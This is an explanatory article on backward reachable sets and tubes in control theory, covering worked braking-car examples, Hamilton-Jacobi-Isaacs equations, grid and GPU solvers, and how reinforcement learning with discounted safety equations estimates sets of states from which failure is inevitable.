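# Backward Reachable Sets: Safety Verification and Learned Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

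## Failure, inevitable failure and the sets that describe them

In control theory and robotics, a backward reachable set contains the states from which a system can no longer avoid breaking a safety constraint, whatever its controller does. For example, a car driving at a wall is in the set once it can no longer brake or swerve in time to avoid a crash. Engineers compute these sets to prove that a machine can stay safe and to decide when to override an automatic controller.

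Let p be the distance to the wall in metres, v the speed in metres per second, and b the brakes' maximum deceleration. Under full braking, the car stops after v/b seconds, and since its average speed is v/2, it covers v²/(2b) metres. If touching the wall at zero speed counts as a crash, a crash is therefore inevitable once p ≤ v²/(2b). This critical distance quadruples when the speed doubles. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it is 25 m for a car with b = 8 m/s² and 50 m for a car with b = 4 m/s².

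*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020), part of a textbook on robot planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it. At very low speeds, the set of states from which collision is inevitable nearly coincides with the obstacle. For a system without momentum, which can stop instantly, the two coincide exactly.

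### State, control, disturbance and failure

The pair (p, v) is the *state* of the car. The state includes speed as well as distance because, with b = 8, a car 20 m from the wall can stop in time at 10 m/s but not at 20 m/s. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes. Here, p decreases at the rate v, and v decreases at the rate u, where the *control* u is the braking the driver selects, from 0 to b. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a control to every state, such as "brake fully whenever the wall is closer than 40 m".

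A *disturbance* is any influence on the motion that the controller does not choose. Suppose a car's brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², but ice may reduce this by up to 2 m/s². In the worst case the car slows at 6 m/s², and the critical distance at 20 m/s rises from 25 m to 33.3 m. At that speed, a car 30 m from the wall stops with 5 m to spare on a dry road but crashes on the worst ice. Its state still counts as one of inevitable failure, because no way of braking guarantees a stop. When disturbances are possible, "inevitable" therefore means only that the controller cannot rule out failure under the worst disturbance within a bound that an engineer has to choose. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (Wang, Leung and Pavone, 2020) describes a robot car surrounded by other cars. If those cars may do anything, a collision is inevitable in this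 sense, even though most drivers in that position avoid one.

The *failure set* F contains the states that already break the constraint. For the car, these are the states with p ≤ 0, at any speed. A *margin function* describes this set by its sign, negative inside and positive outside. Most authors count the border, where the function is zero, as failure. For the car, g(p, v) = p works. For obstacles of arbitrary shape, the usual choice is the signed distance to the nearest obstacle.

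The margin measures only the current distance, not whether the car can still stop. At 24 m and 20 m/s the margin is +24, but a car with b = 8 needs 25 m to stop, so failure is already inevitable. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) describes the same problem for a mass on a line that must not pass a position C. A rule that only requires the position to be at most C allows the mass to be at C with positive speed, and inertia then carries it past. Subtracting the minimum stopping distance from the margin fixes the rule, because full braking keeps the mass within its limit wherever the result is zero or more. For the car, the result is p − v²/(2b).

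### The backward reachable tube and the safe set

The *backward reachable tube* (BRT) of F over a horizon T generalises the stopping-distance rule to any system:

BRT(F, T) = { x₀ : ∀ π_u ∃ π_d ∃ t ∈ [0, T] with x(t) ∈ F }

Here x(t) is the state at time t of a system that starts at x₀ and follows the control policy π_u and the disturbance policy π_d. In words, for every control policy, some disturbance leads to failure within the horizon.

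A tube computed over too short a horizon misses some states from which failure is inevitable. In one second of full braking from 20 m/s, the car with b = 8 covers 16 m, so at that speed its one-second tube extends 16 m from the wall. A car 20 m away is outside this tube but still cannot avoid hitting the wall. The tube reaches its full 25 m once the horizon covers the 2.5 seconds that the car needs to stop.

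As T goes to infinity, the BRT becomes the infinite-horizon BRT. Its complement is the *safe set*, the states from which some control policy avoids F forever against every disturbance policy. For systems without disturbances, *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the safe set as the largest set of states outside F within which a controller can keep the system indefinitely. A safety filter overrides a controller that is about to take the system into the BRT, so it requires the boundary of the safe set.

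The failure set depends only on the environment, while the backward reachable tube (BRT) also depends on the machine. Two cars with different braking power facing the same wall therefore have the same failure set but different BRTs. This distinction matters in practice for inverse constraint learning, which infers an unknown constraint from demonstrations that obey it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method infers the BRT rather than the failure set.

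Strictly, a *backward reachable set* (BRS) is narrower than a tube because it covers only arrival in F at one exact time. Safety also depends on earlier arrivals. If a barrier one metre deep replaces the wall, 10 m ahead of the car at 20 m/s, the equations do not stop the car on impact. After exactly two seconds it has travelled between 24 m and 40 m, depending on the braking, and is past the barrier in every case. Its starting state is therefore in the two-second BRT but not in the two-second BRS. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) had to close this loophole in their proof in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. They froze the motion once a trajectory entered the target, so that it could not leave through the other side.

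### Who moves first

The definition of the BRT puts the control policy first and lets the disturbance depend on it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the standard method for computing these sets, effectively uses the same order, although its definition names the disturbance first: there exists a disturbance strategy such that, for all control signals, the system enters the target. This strategy maps each control signal to a disturbance signal, and it cannot treat two control signals differently before they differ. The disturbance can therefore depend on the current control but not on future controls, so at each instant the control is effectively chosen first.

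Bansal and colleagues explain that a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including whichever one happens to be worst for the control the system applies. This does not assume that a disturbance, such as ice on the road, reacts to the driver's braking.

Mitchell and colleagues compare the rule of reply with three alternatives. If both sides had to fix their whole signals in advance, the controller could not use feedback, which real controllers do. If the disturbance could depend on future controls, it would be using information that is not physically available. Letting both sides depend on the current state might be the most faithful model, but it is harder to turn into an equation. They choose the rule of reply because its error can only make the tube larger than the state-feedback version.

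The CMU Intent Lab describes the advantage of choosing second as small, and it disappears when control and disturbance enter the dynamics as separate terms. In the braking example, ice reduces deceleration by at most 2 m/s², whatever the driver does. The order would decide the outcome if a disturbance could reverse the steering. If the disturbance could respond to the driver's current choice, it could turn every swerve towards the obstacle, but a driver who knew of the reversal beforehand could always compensate.

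A second source of pessimism is that the worst-case disturbance may jump from one value to another at any moment. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this can be too pessimistic when the unknown quantity is constant or changes slowly, like the mass of a loaded lorry.

### Learned policies and the constrained decision problem

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns a policy by trial and error from a *reward*, a number that scores each step. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and control determine the next state or its probabilities. For example, the highway planner of Wang and colleagues searches for the sequence of controls with the greatest expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. Its reward favours getting through traffic quickly, and later rewards may count for less.

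A reward for speed promises nothing about crashes, so safe RL adds a cost with a ceiling. In the notation of Qadri and colleagues, the constrained problem is to

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ,

where J(π, f) is the expected total of f along the trajectories of the policy π, r is the reward, c the cost and δ the limit. The constraint binds an average. If each crash costs 1 and δ is 0.01, the problem tolerates one crash in a hundred runs. The BRT, by contrast, concerns what a controller can guarantee from each single state. There is also a matter of timing. A cost that attaches only to states in F arrives on impact, when the braking that would have prevented it was due 25 m earlier, and the learner has to trace the connection back for itself.

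A learned policy may well fail from states where a better policy would stay safe. For example, a driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s², in a car capable of 8 m/s², will hit a wall from any distance up to 50 m when travelling at 20 m/s, though the car's BRT ends at 25 m. Between those distances, the crash is due to the policy, because braking harder would avoid it. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that, for any policy, the region from which it stays safe forever is a subset of the region from which some policy does. In terms of failure, F lies inside the BRT, which lies inside the set of states from which the given policy fails.

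Papers on safe RL differ in which of these sets they study. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines both the set for one policy and the largest set over all policies, and gives the example of a fast vehicle close to an obstacle, which is safe now but will crash under any policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses the set for the current policy, which changes as the policy learns. The right response to a crash depends on which set is involved. If the timid driver crashes from 40 m, it needs more training, but no braking skill could prevent a crash from 20 m, so the remedy there is to approach more slowly.

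Sometimes a simple policy achieves the best possible set. In the emergency-braking example in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the maximum deceleration is 10 m/s², that policy is to brake fully at every step. From 20 m/s, the vehicle stops within 20 m, and no other policy can stop it in a shorter distance. But a vehicle that always brakes makes no progress, so the constrained problem keeps reward as its objective and treats safety only as a constraint.

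### Forward and backward reachability in verification

Verifying a system means proving that it meets a specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) distinguishes this from falsification, the search for an input that makes the system violate the specification. Falsification can expose a fault, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets the specification. Simulation has the same weakness, because each run checks a single trajectory and a continuous system has infinitely many. Reachability analysis instead analyzes whole families of trajectories at once.

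*Forward* reachability starts from a set of initial states and collects every state to which they can lead. It can be used to check whether a particular controller, started from those states, can ever enter F. *Backward* reachability starts from F and collects the states that lead into it, so it shows which starting states to forbid. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) applies both to a learned policy. It first computes a forward tube to determine whether the policy is unsafe and, if it is, computes a backward tube to find the states that lead to failure. Both tubes describe only the policy being tested.

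Mitchell proves in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that forward and backward constructions give the same answer when safety must hold for every possible input. This equivalence does not hold when the question is whether *some* control keeps the system safe. Of the constructions Mitchell examines, only the backward tube for unavoidable entry always answers that question correctly.

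In his example, a point moves right at unit speed and can also move up or down at up to unit speed. It starts in a box that spans 0 to 2 horizontally and −2 to 2 vertically. An obstacle spans 5 to 7 horizontally and −4 to 4 vertically. From the middle of the box's right-hand edge, the point reaches the obstacle in three units of time but needs four to get above or below it, so it cannot avoid a collision. The backward tube consists of the obstacle and a triangle that points left from it, with its tip at 1 on the horizontal axis. The tip lies inside the starting box, so the analysis correctly detects the danger.

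The forward counterpart contains the places that at least one trajectory from the box reaches, whatever the control does. It adds a triangle pointing right, with its tip at 4. The tip falls short of the obstacle, so the system wrongly appears safe. With a tall box and a short obstacle, the tip is at 6 and touches the obstacle, so the system appears unsafe even though every starting point has an escape. Both errors come from the order of the quantifiers. The forward construction selects the starting state after the control, so a different starting state can reach the obstacle under each control. Safety analysis has to fix the starting state first and then determine what the controller can do from there.

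Forward sets can also be too cautious. Motion planners for traffic often use the set of places that other cars could reach in place of the set of inevitable collision states, which is harder to compute. Wang and colleagues find this overly conservative when vehicles interact, and prefer backward analysis because it accounts for the robot's ability to react as events unfold.

### Origins in viability theory and differential games

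Mathematicians arrived at these sets separately in two fields. Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s, studies the starting states from which a system can remain within given limits for ever. These states form the *viability kernel*, an older name for the safe set. The theory of differential games, which Rufus Isaacs set out in a 1967 book, studies pursuit and evasion in continuous time. Isaacs worked out capture regions, the positions from which a pursuer can catch an evader whatever the evader does. If the disturbance is the pursuer and the controller is the evader, the capture region is the BRT.

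Mitchell and colleagues proved that the sign of the solution to a particular partial differential equation shows whether a state lies in this region, and applied the method to air traffic. Controllers have to keep aircraft more than five nautical miles apart. For each pair, the method treats one aircraft as the evader and the other as the pursuer, then swaps the roles, and flags a conflict if either aircraft lies in the other's reachable set. That set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards. In about 1,600 cases from the Oakland control centre, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, which is few for an analysis that assumes the other pilot is hostile. The setting was favourable, though, because a very simple model of motion predicts real traffic well at high altitude.

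### Names that mean opposite things

The terminology has never been standardized. Mitchell and colleagues use "backward reachable set" for what most later papers call a backward reachable tube. *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* (2021) records the name "robust inevitable backward reachable tube". Roboticists use "region of inevitable collision" and also "inevitable collision states", the term in the paper of that name, which covers moving obstacles as well as fixed ones. These differences are harmless because all the terms refer to states from which failure is unavoidable.

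Other papers use the same terms for the opposite set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) defines the "backward reachable set" as the states from which an admissible controller can keep the system within its safety limits. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) starts its "backward reachable tube" from a goal and calls the states inside it safe. Treating that tube as unsafe would mean avoiding every state from which the car can reach its goal.

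*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains the logic of this usage. If the target is a set of failures, the tube contains the states from which the system enters the target despite the best control. If the target is a goal, control and disturbance exchange roles, and the tube contains the states from which the best control reaches the goal despite the worst disturbance. The quantifier on the control therefore distinguishes the two cases. "For every control" means that the system cannot avoid the target, and "there exists a control" means that the controller can reach it. Mitchell calls the set of states that reach the target under every input *minimal* and the set of states that reach it under at least one input *maximal*. Few papers have adopted these terms, though *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using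 Set Propagation* (2023) uses them.

"Safe set" is ambiguous too. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, it contains every state that currently satisfies the constraint, including the car 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the states that can stay safe are called the "feasible set". Sign conventions also differ, with *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* giving safe states negative values and *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) giving them positive ones.

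## Computing the set on a grid

The braking car's backward reachable tube has a simple formula, but for most systems engineers compute the tube numerically on a grid of sample states. They choose the margin function, the dynamics, the disturbance bound and the horizon, then the range and spacing of the grid. Each grid point starts with its margin as its value. A solver then works backwards in time, lowering the value of any point from which even the best control leads to a lower value. It stops when it has covered the horizon or the values no longer change. The points with final values of zero or below make up the tube.

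### A car on whole numbers

Suppose the distance p to the wall and the speed v are whole numbers, with v at most 3. In each step the car either holds its speed or cuts it by 1, and then moves v cells towards the wall, where v is the new speed. The failure set is p ≤ 0, and there is no disturbance.

The first pass marks (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), the states from which both choices lead straight into the failure set. From (1, 2), a car that brakes still moves one cell and reaches the wall. From (1, 3) and (2, 3), it moves two cells, which is also too far.

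The first pass does not mark (3, 3), because braking from there leads to (1, 2), which is outside the failure set. The second pass adds (3, 3), because the car cannot avoid the wall from (1, 2), and holding its speed at (3, 3) takes it into the wall in one step. The third pass adds nothing. From (4, 3), for example, the car can brake to (2, 2), then to (1, 1), and then stop one cell from the wall. The tube consists of the failure set and the four marked states.

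### From marks to values

Marks show whether the car can escape but not by how much. The safety value function V also records the smallest margin that the best controller will ever meet. It satisfies the recursion

V(s) = min{ g(s), max_u min_d V(s′) },

where g is the margin function and s′ is the state that follows s under control u and disturbance d. The worst margin from s onwards is either the present one or the worst one still to come, whichever is lower. The controller picks u to make the future value as high as possible, and the disturbance then picks d to make it as low as possible.

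For the car, g is p. Starting from V = g and applying the recursion repeatedly gives these values:

| State (p, v) | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The final value is p − v(v − 1)/2, the distance left after the hardest possible braking. Two of the doomed states, (1, 2) and (3, 3), have a value of exactly zero because the car only just touches the wall. Counting only negative values as unsafe would wrongly classify both states as safe.

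A disturbance enlarges the tube. Suppose a slope can carry the car one extra cell in any step in which it is still moving. A car that brakes from (2, 2) can now travel two cells instead of one and hit the wall. The tube then includes every state with p ≤ 2 at speed 2 and p ≤ 5 at speed 3, so it has seven states outside the failure set instead of four.

### The continuous-time equation

Real machines move continuously. Let f(x, u, d) be the rate at which the state x changes, and let t run from −T up to 0, the end of the horizon. Over a short time step Δt, the recursion becomes approximately

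V(x, t) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(x + f(x, u, d)Δt, t + Δt) }.

To first order, the future value is V(x, t) + Δt(∂V/∂t + ∇V · f), where ∇V contains the slopes of V along each axis of the state space. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and dividing the future part by Δt gives

0 = min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) },

with V(x, 0) = g(x). This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) variational inequality, in the form used by Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*. For a smooth function, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) shows that the expansion leaves an error proportional to Δt² in each step, or to Δt after the division. The true value function usually has kinks, where the slopes do not exist. Mathematicians therefore look for a *viscosity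 solution*, a generalised kind of solution that allows kinks.

The product ∇V · f is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves. The max-min expression, called the Hamiltonian, is the highest rate the controller can guarantee when the disturbance responds to its choice. The term ∂V/∂t is the change due to time passing within the horizon, and it vanishes once the values have converged. Both quantities inside the outer minimum are nonnegative, and at least one is always zero. If V equals g, the worst moment is now. If V is below g, the worst moment is still ahead, and the value stays constant along the best trajectory until then.

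This holds for the braking car, whose value function p − v²/(2b) has slope 1 in p and −v/b in v. Under full braking, p changes at rate −v and v at rate −b, so the value changes at rate −v + v = 0. Under any gentler braking, the value falls.

Without the outer minimum, the equation describes the backward reachable set for one exact time, because V is then only the margin at time 0. The outer minimum keeps V at or below g everywhere, so an earlier collision, such as the one with the thin barrier, still counts. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, achieve the same effect by keeping the smaller of the old and new values after every time step. In the software that Bansal and colleagues describe, one setting switches between the set and the tube, and another determines whether the control steers toward or away from the target. If either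 setting is wrong, the software will compute the wrong set, but the plot will still look plausible.

### What the sign of the value settles

The last step of the procedure, reading the tube off the sign of V, relies on level set theorems. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, July 2026) corrected errors in several published versions of these theorems. In the corrected theorem, the controller can avoid failure over the horizon exactly where V > 0, and the disturbance can force failure exactly where V ≤ 0.

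The theorem needs two conditions that earlier work often overlooked. First, the failure set must include its border. Second, for a given state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that if two velocities are possible, so is every velocity on the straight line between them. The 2005 theorem of Mitchell and colleagues lacks this convexity condition.

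Hirsch and colleagues show why it matters with the example of a point moving forwards at unit speed towards a single-point obstacle. The controller can push sideways at any speed up to 1, while the disturbance must push left or right at exactly 1. By alternating quickly between left and right, the disturbance can keep the point arbitrarily close to its original line. The controller therefore cannot guarantee any positive miss distance, so the value is zero and the starting state is unsafe under the 2005 theorem.

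In fact the controller can always avoid the obstacle. It waits until the disturbance has moved the point slightly to one side and then pushes at full speed in the same direction. The disturbance can cancel this push but not reverse it, so the point never returns to the line. If the disturbance could also take any value between its two extremes, it could cancel the control from the start and force a collision.

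A similar problem arises when the controller is meant to reach a target. The target then has to exclude its border, because otherwise a value of zero may mean that the controller can get arbitrarily close without ever arriving.

Hirsch and colleagues do not consider these errors an immediate concern for practitioners. In their examples the disputed states lie on a line, which is thinner than any grid can resolve. The convexity condition also holds whenever the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and its range is convex, as with ice that can weaken the brakes by any amount up to a limit. Even without that condition, only a value of exactly zero is ambiguous. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) proves that the controller can succeed wherever the value is positive and that the disturbance can defeat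 it wherever the value is negative. Counting zero as unsafe may therefore enlarge the tube slightly, but it never marks a dangerous state as safe.

### How a computed tube goes wrong

Numerical error widens the uncertain band around the boundary. The car with whole-number states always lands on a grid point, but a continuous system usually lands between points. Suppose a coarser grid put (3, 3) and (4, 3) into one cell. A solver that tested only (4, 3) would mark the whole cell safe, although a crash from (3, 3) is inevitable. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that ordinary grid solvers do not guarantee that every state they mark safe is safe.

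Their alternative computes bounds that hold for every state in a cell. It takes the margin at the centre and subtracts the most that the margin can drop within the cell. For each control, it then finds all the cells where the system might land and assumes it lands in the worst one. This gives a lower bound on the value, and if the bound is positive, the whole cell is safe. For an upper bound, it uses the highest margin within the cell and assumes the system lands in the best cell. If the upper bound is zero or negative, the whole cell is in the tube. The program splits any cell that neither bound can classify and computes the bounds again.

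The lower bound is valid even if the program tries only some of the available controls, because leaving out controls can only make a state look less safe. The upper bound is valid only if the program considers all of them. Tabbara and colleagues tested the method on five systems without disturbances, with up to five dimensions.

The usual way to check an ordinary solver's result is to refine the grid and see whether the boundary moves. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) compares two ways of computing the same set on grids of 50 to 300 points per axis. The gap between the two boundaries shrank as the grid got finer, and at 300 points even the largest gap was smaller than the grid spacing.

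Some uncertainty always remains, and *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which estimates values from random samples, recommends reporting it. If the total error is at most E, a state counts as safe only when its estimated value is above E and as unsafe only when it is below −E. States with values in between are undetermined. Reporting this classification is more informative than reporting an average error, which can look small because most states are far from the boundary and their signs are easy to get right.

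The edge of the grid is another source of error. Bansal and colleagues advise making the grid large enough to enclose the whole tube, since a solver has to extrapolate values beyond the edge. Weekly and Bayen measured the effect on a four-dimensional problem in which the tube touches the edge. With default settings, their program's tube was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than the one from hj_reachability, a widely used solver from Stanford. When they gave hj_reachability their own rule for extending values past the edge, its tube shrank by 5.6 per cent. When they also matched a smoothing term, the two tubes agreed to within 0.6 per cent. This is good evidence that both programs solve the same equation correctly, but it doesn't show which edge rule comes closer to the true tube.

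Stopping too early is dangerous because the values start at the margin and only fall, so an unfinished tube is too small. After one pass, for example, the car on whole numbers still appears safe at (3, 3). Herbert and colleagues continue until no value changes by more than 0.001 in a time step of 0.01. If extending the horizon makes the tube grow, the original horizon was too short to establish permanent safety.

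A disturbance bound that is too low is harder to detect, because the solver computes the set correctly for that bound and refining the grid won't fix the result. An engineer who left the slope out of the example would classify (2, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 3) as safe, though all three are unsafe with the slope. The mistake shows only in operation, when measured disturbances exceed the bound or a machine that started outside the tube fails despite using the best control.

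### The cost of more dimensions

A finer grid reduces numerical error, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 200 points on each of three axes has 8 million points. A grid with only 100 points on each of six axes has 10¹², which would take four terabytes to store at four bytes per value. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) gives this growth as the reason the classical method is still limited to systems with few dimensions.

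A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, because a standard solver becomes unstable if information can cross too much of a cell in one step. Doubling the number of points per axis in three dimensions therefore requires eight times as many points and twice as many steps, or about 16 times the work. In Weekly and Bayen's measurements, a three-dimensional computation took about 11 times as long with 101 points per axis as with 51.

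**Decomposition** splits a system into parts with fewer dimensions. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) divides a six-dimensional model of a four-rotor drone (quadrotor) into two four-dimensional parts. One contains horizontal position and speed, the other contains vertical position and speed, and both include the drone's tilt and rate of rotation. With 100 points per axis, this reduces the grid from 10¹² points to 2 × 10⁸. A ten-dimensional quadrotor model splits into parts with four, four and two dimensions.

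Recombining the parts can misclassify safe states as unsafe. A drone hits a box only if its horizontal and vertical positions are both within the box's limits at the same moment. The tube for each direction shows that the drone will come within the box's limits in that direction at some time, but not when. Combining the two tubes would therefore also classify a drone as unsafe if it is directly below the box at one moment and level with it, but off to the side, at another.

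Chen and colleagues instead compute the backward reachable set of each part for every exact time, combine the sets for the same time, and take the union of the results. Without disturbances, this gives the exact tube as long as none of the combined sets is empty. If one is empty, the union may miss part of the tube. With disturbances, the result can be slightly too cautious.

For systems that do not split as cleanly, *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (2019) uses overlapping parts and computes a tube that may be larger than the true one but never smaller. For a five-dimensional car with k grid points per axis, this reduces the computation from the order of k⁵ to k⁴ or k³, depending on the split.

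**Warm starts** save time when an engineer has already solved a similar problem. If a drone picks up a package or the wind strengthens, the solver can start from the old values instead of the margins. Herbert and colleagues prove that the resulting tube always contains the true one. It is exact if none of the old values is lower than the correct new value, as happens when the failure set has grown, the controls have weakened or the disturbance has become stronger.

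A warm start does not always save time. For a ten-dimensional quadcopter, it took 2.8 hours instead of 3.7 when the mass and wind bounds had increased, but 0.67 hours instead of 0.68 when they had decreased. In a two-dimensional example with a weaker disturbance, it was slower, taking 11.7 seconds instead of 6.0. But if a warm start begins with a tube that is too large, every intermediate result is safe to use, unlike those of a standard computation.

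**Graphics processors** update many grid points at once. In November 2026, Weekly and Bayen reported a solver fast enough to recompute some tubes while a robot is moving. They compared it with hj_reachability on the same workstation processor and at the same numerical precision:

| Problem | Points per axis | Weekly and Bayen | hj_reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D vehicle in constant wind | 200 | 6.8 ms | 86 ms |
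| 2D vehicle in wind that varies by place | 200 | 13.6 ms | 159 ms |
| 3D pursuit | 51 | 8.9 ms | 52 ms |
| 3D pursuit | 101 | 102 ms | 804 ms |
| 4D pursuit | 31 | 16.4 ms | 150 ms |
| 4D pursuit | 51 | 222 ms | 3,885 ms |

A robot that updates its safety check 30 times a second has 33 milliseconds for each computation. The four-dimensional problem fits within that limit only on the coarse grid with 31 points per axis. On a processor small enough to build into a robot, the same problem took 54 milliseconds, which allows 19 updates a second.

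At these speeds, a vehicle could recompute its tube whenever its estimate of the wind or the road's grip changes, instead of relying on one computed before the journey. Weekly and Bayen have not tested whether this makes a robot safer and leave that comparison to future work. Their solver does not change the exponential growth, so they still recommend decomposition or learned approximations above four dimensions.

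## Estimating the set with reinforcement learning and neural networks

A neural network stores a value function in a fixed number of parameters, so its memory use does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as a grid's does. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) notes that engineers have used grid methods on systems with at most six dimensions, whereas one learned value function covers a 112-dimensional state that includes lidar readings. Training repeatedly updates the value function at sampled states instead of sweeping over all the grid points. The difficulty is finding an update that converges without changing which states are classified as ones from which failure is unavoidable.

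### Why a sum of rewards is the wrong quantity

Safety depends on the worst moment, but ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, in which good moments can offset the worst one. Suppose the reward at each step is the margin. A car with margins of 10, 10 and −0.5 crashes with a total of 19.5, while a car with margins of 1, 1 and 1 survives with a total of 3, so maximising the sum favours the crash. A large penalty for crashing would reverse this ranking, but enough reward elsewhere could still outweigh the penalty. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call additive payoffs "unsuitable for reasoning about safety".

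A total cost can still identify the safe states if the cost is positive in the failure set and zero everywhere else. Nothing can then offset a failure, so the smallest total a controller can achieve is zero exactly where it can stay safe. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind in continuous time, with a specially designed running cost whose total is negative exactly inside the tube. But the controller incurs such a cost only on impact, and the total does not measure how close a near miss will be. Most methods therefore keep the margin and change the recursion.

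### Why the undiscounted recursion may not settle

The recursion from the grid, V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)} without disturbances, has more than one solution. The car on whole numbers shows why. Let the margin now be p − 0.5, which leaves the failure set unchanged but keeps every state away from exactly zero. A car that has stopped one cell from the wall stays there, so its next state is its present one, and the recursion becomes

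V(1, 0) = min{0.5, V(1, 0)}.

The correct value, 0.5, satisfies this equation, but so does any lower number, such as −7. A grid solver finds the right solution because it starts from the margin and lowers values only where the recursion requires it. A neural network starts from random values. If it starts at −7, the recursion never raises the value, so a safe state stays in the tube permanently.

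An update avoids this problem if it is a *contraction*, meaning it multiplies the largest gap between any two value functions by at most a fixed factor below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. The undiscounted recursion is not a contraction, because the gap of 7.5 between the two values for the stopped car never shrinks.

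### The discounted safety equation

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, obtained a contraction by discounting the future. A year later Fisac and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning with the equation

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max_u V(s′) },

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. To see that it is a contraction, take two value functions that differ by at most D. Their maxima over the controls differ by at most D, and so do the minima of those maxima with the same g(s). Multiplying by γ leaves a gap of at most γD. For the stopped car with γ = 0.9, one update raises −7 to −6.25 and so cuts the gap from 7.5 to 6.75. Reducing an error a hundredfold takes about 44 updates of every state at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99.

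Learning does not require a model of the dynamics. In Q-learning, the learner estimates a value Q(s, u) for each state-control pair. After trying u in s, it observes the margin and the next state, computes the right-hand side of the equation using the highest Q-value in the next state, and moves Q(s, u) a small step towards the result. Fisac and colleagues checked sets learned in this way against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to tasks where the system must also reach a goal.

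Observed transitions include only the disturbances that occurred, which are not necessarily the worst possible ones. The table of methods in the survey by Ganai and colleagues lists no disturbance for either of these two studies. If the next state is random, the recursion averages over outcomes, and the average can indicate safety even when some outcomes are crashes. For that case, the survey describes an alternative that learns the probability of ever failing. This probability is 1 inside the failure set. Elsewhere, it is the lowest expected probability in the next state that any policy can achieve.

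### When a doomed state looks safe

The term (1 − γ)g(s) mixes the present margin into the value, and this can change its sign. From (3, 3), the hardest braking takes the car to (1, 2) and then to (0, 1), with margins of 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Working backwards gives

V(0, 1) = −0.5
V(1, 2) = 0.5(1 − γ) − 0.5γ = 0.5 − γ
V(3, 3) = 2.5(1 − γ) + γ(0.5 − γ) = 2.5 − 2γ − γ².

The last value is −0.11 at γ = 0.9 but +0.26 at γ = 0.8, although the crash is inevitable either way. The sign changes at about γ = 0.87.

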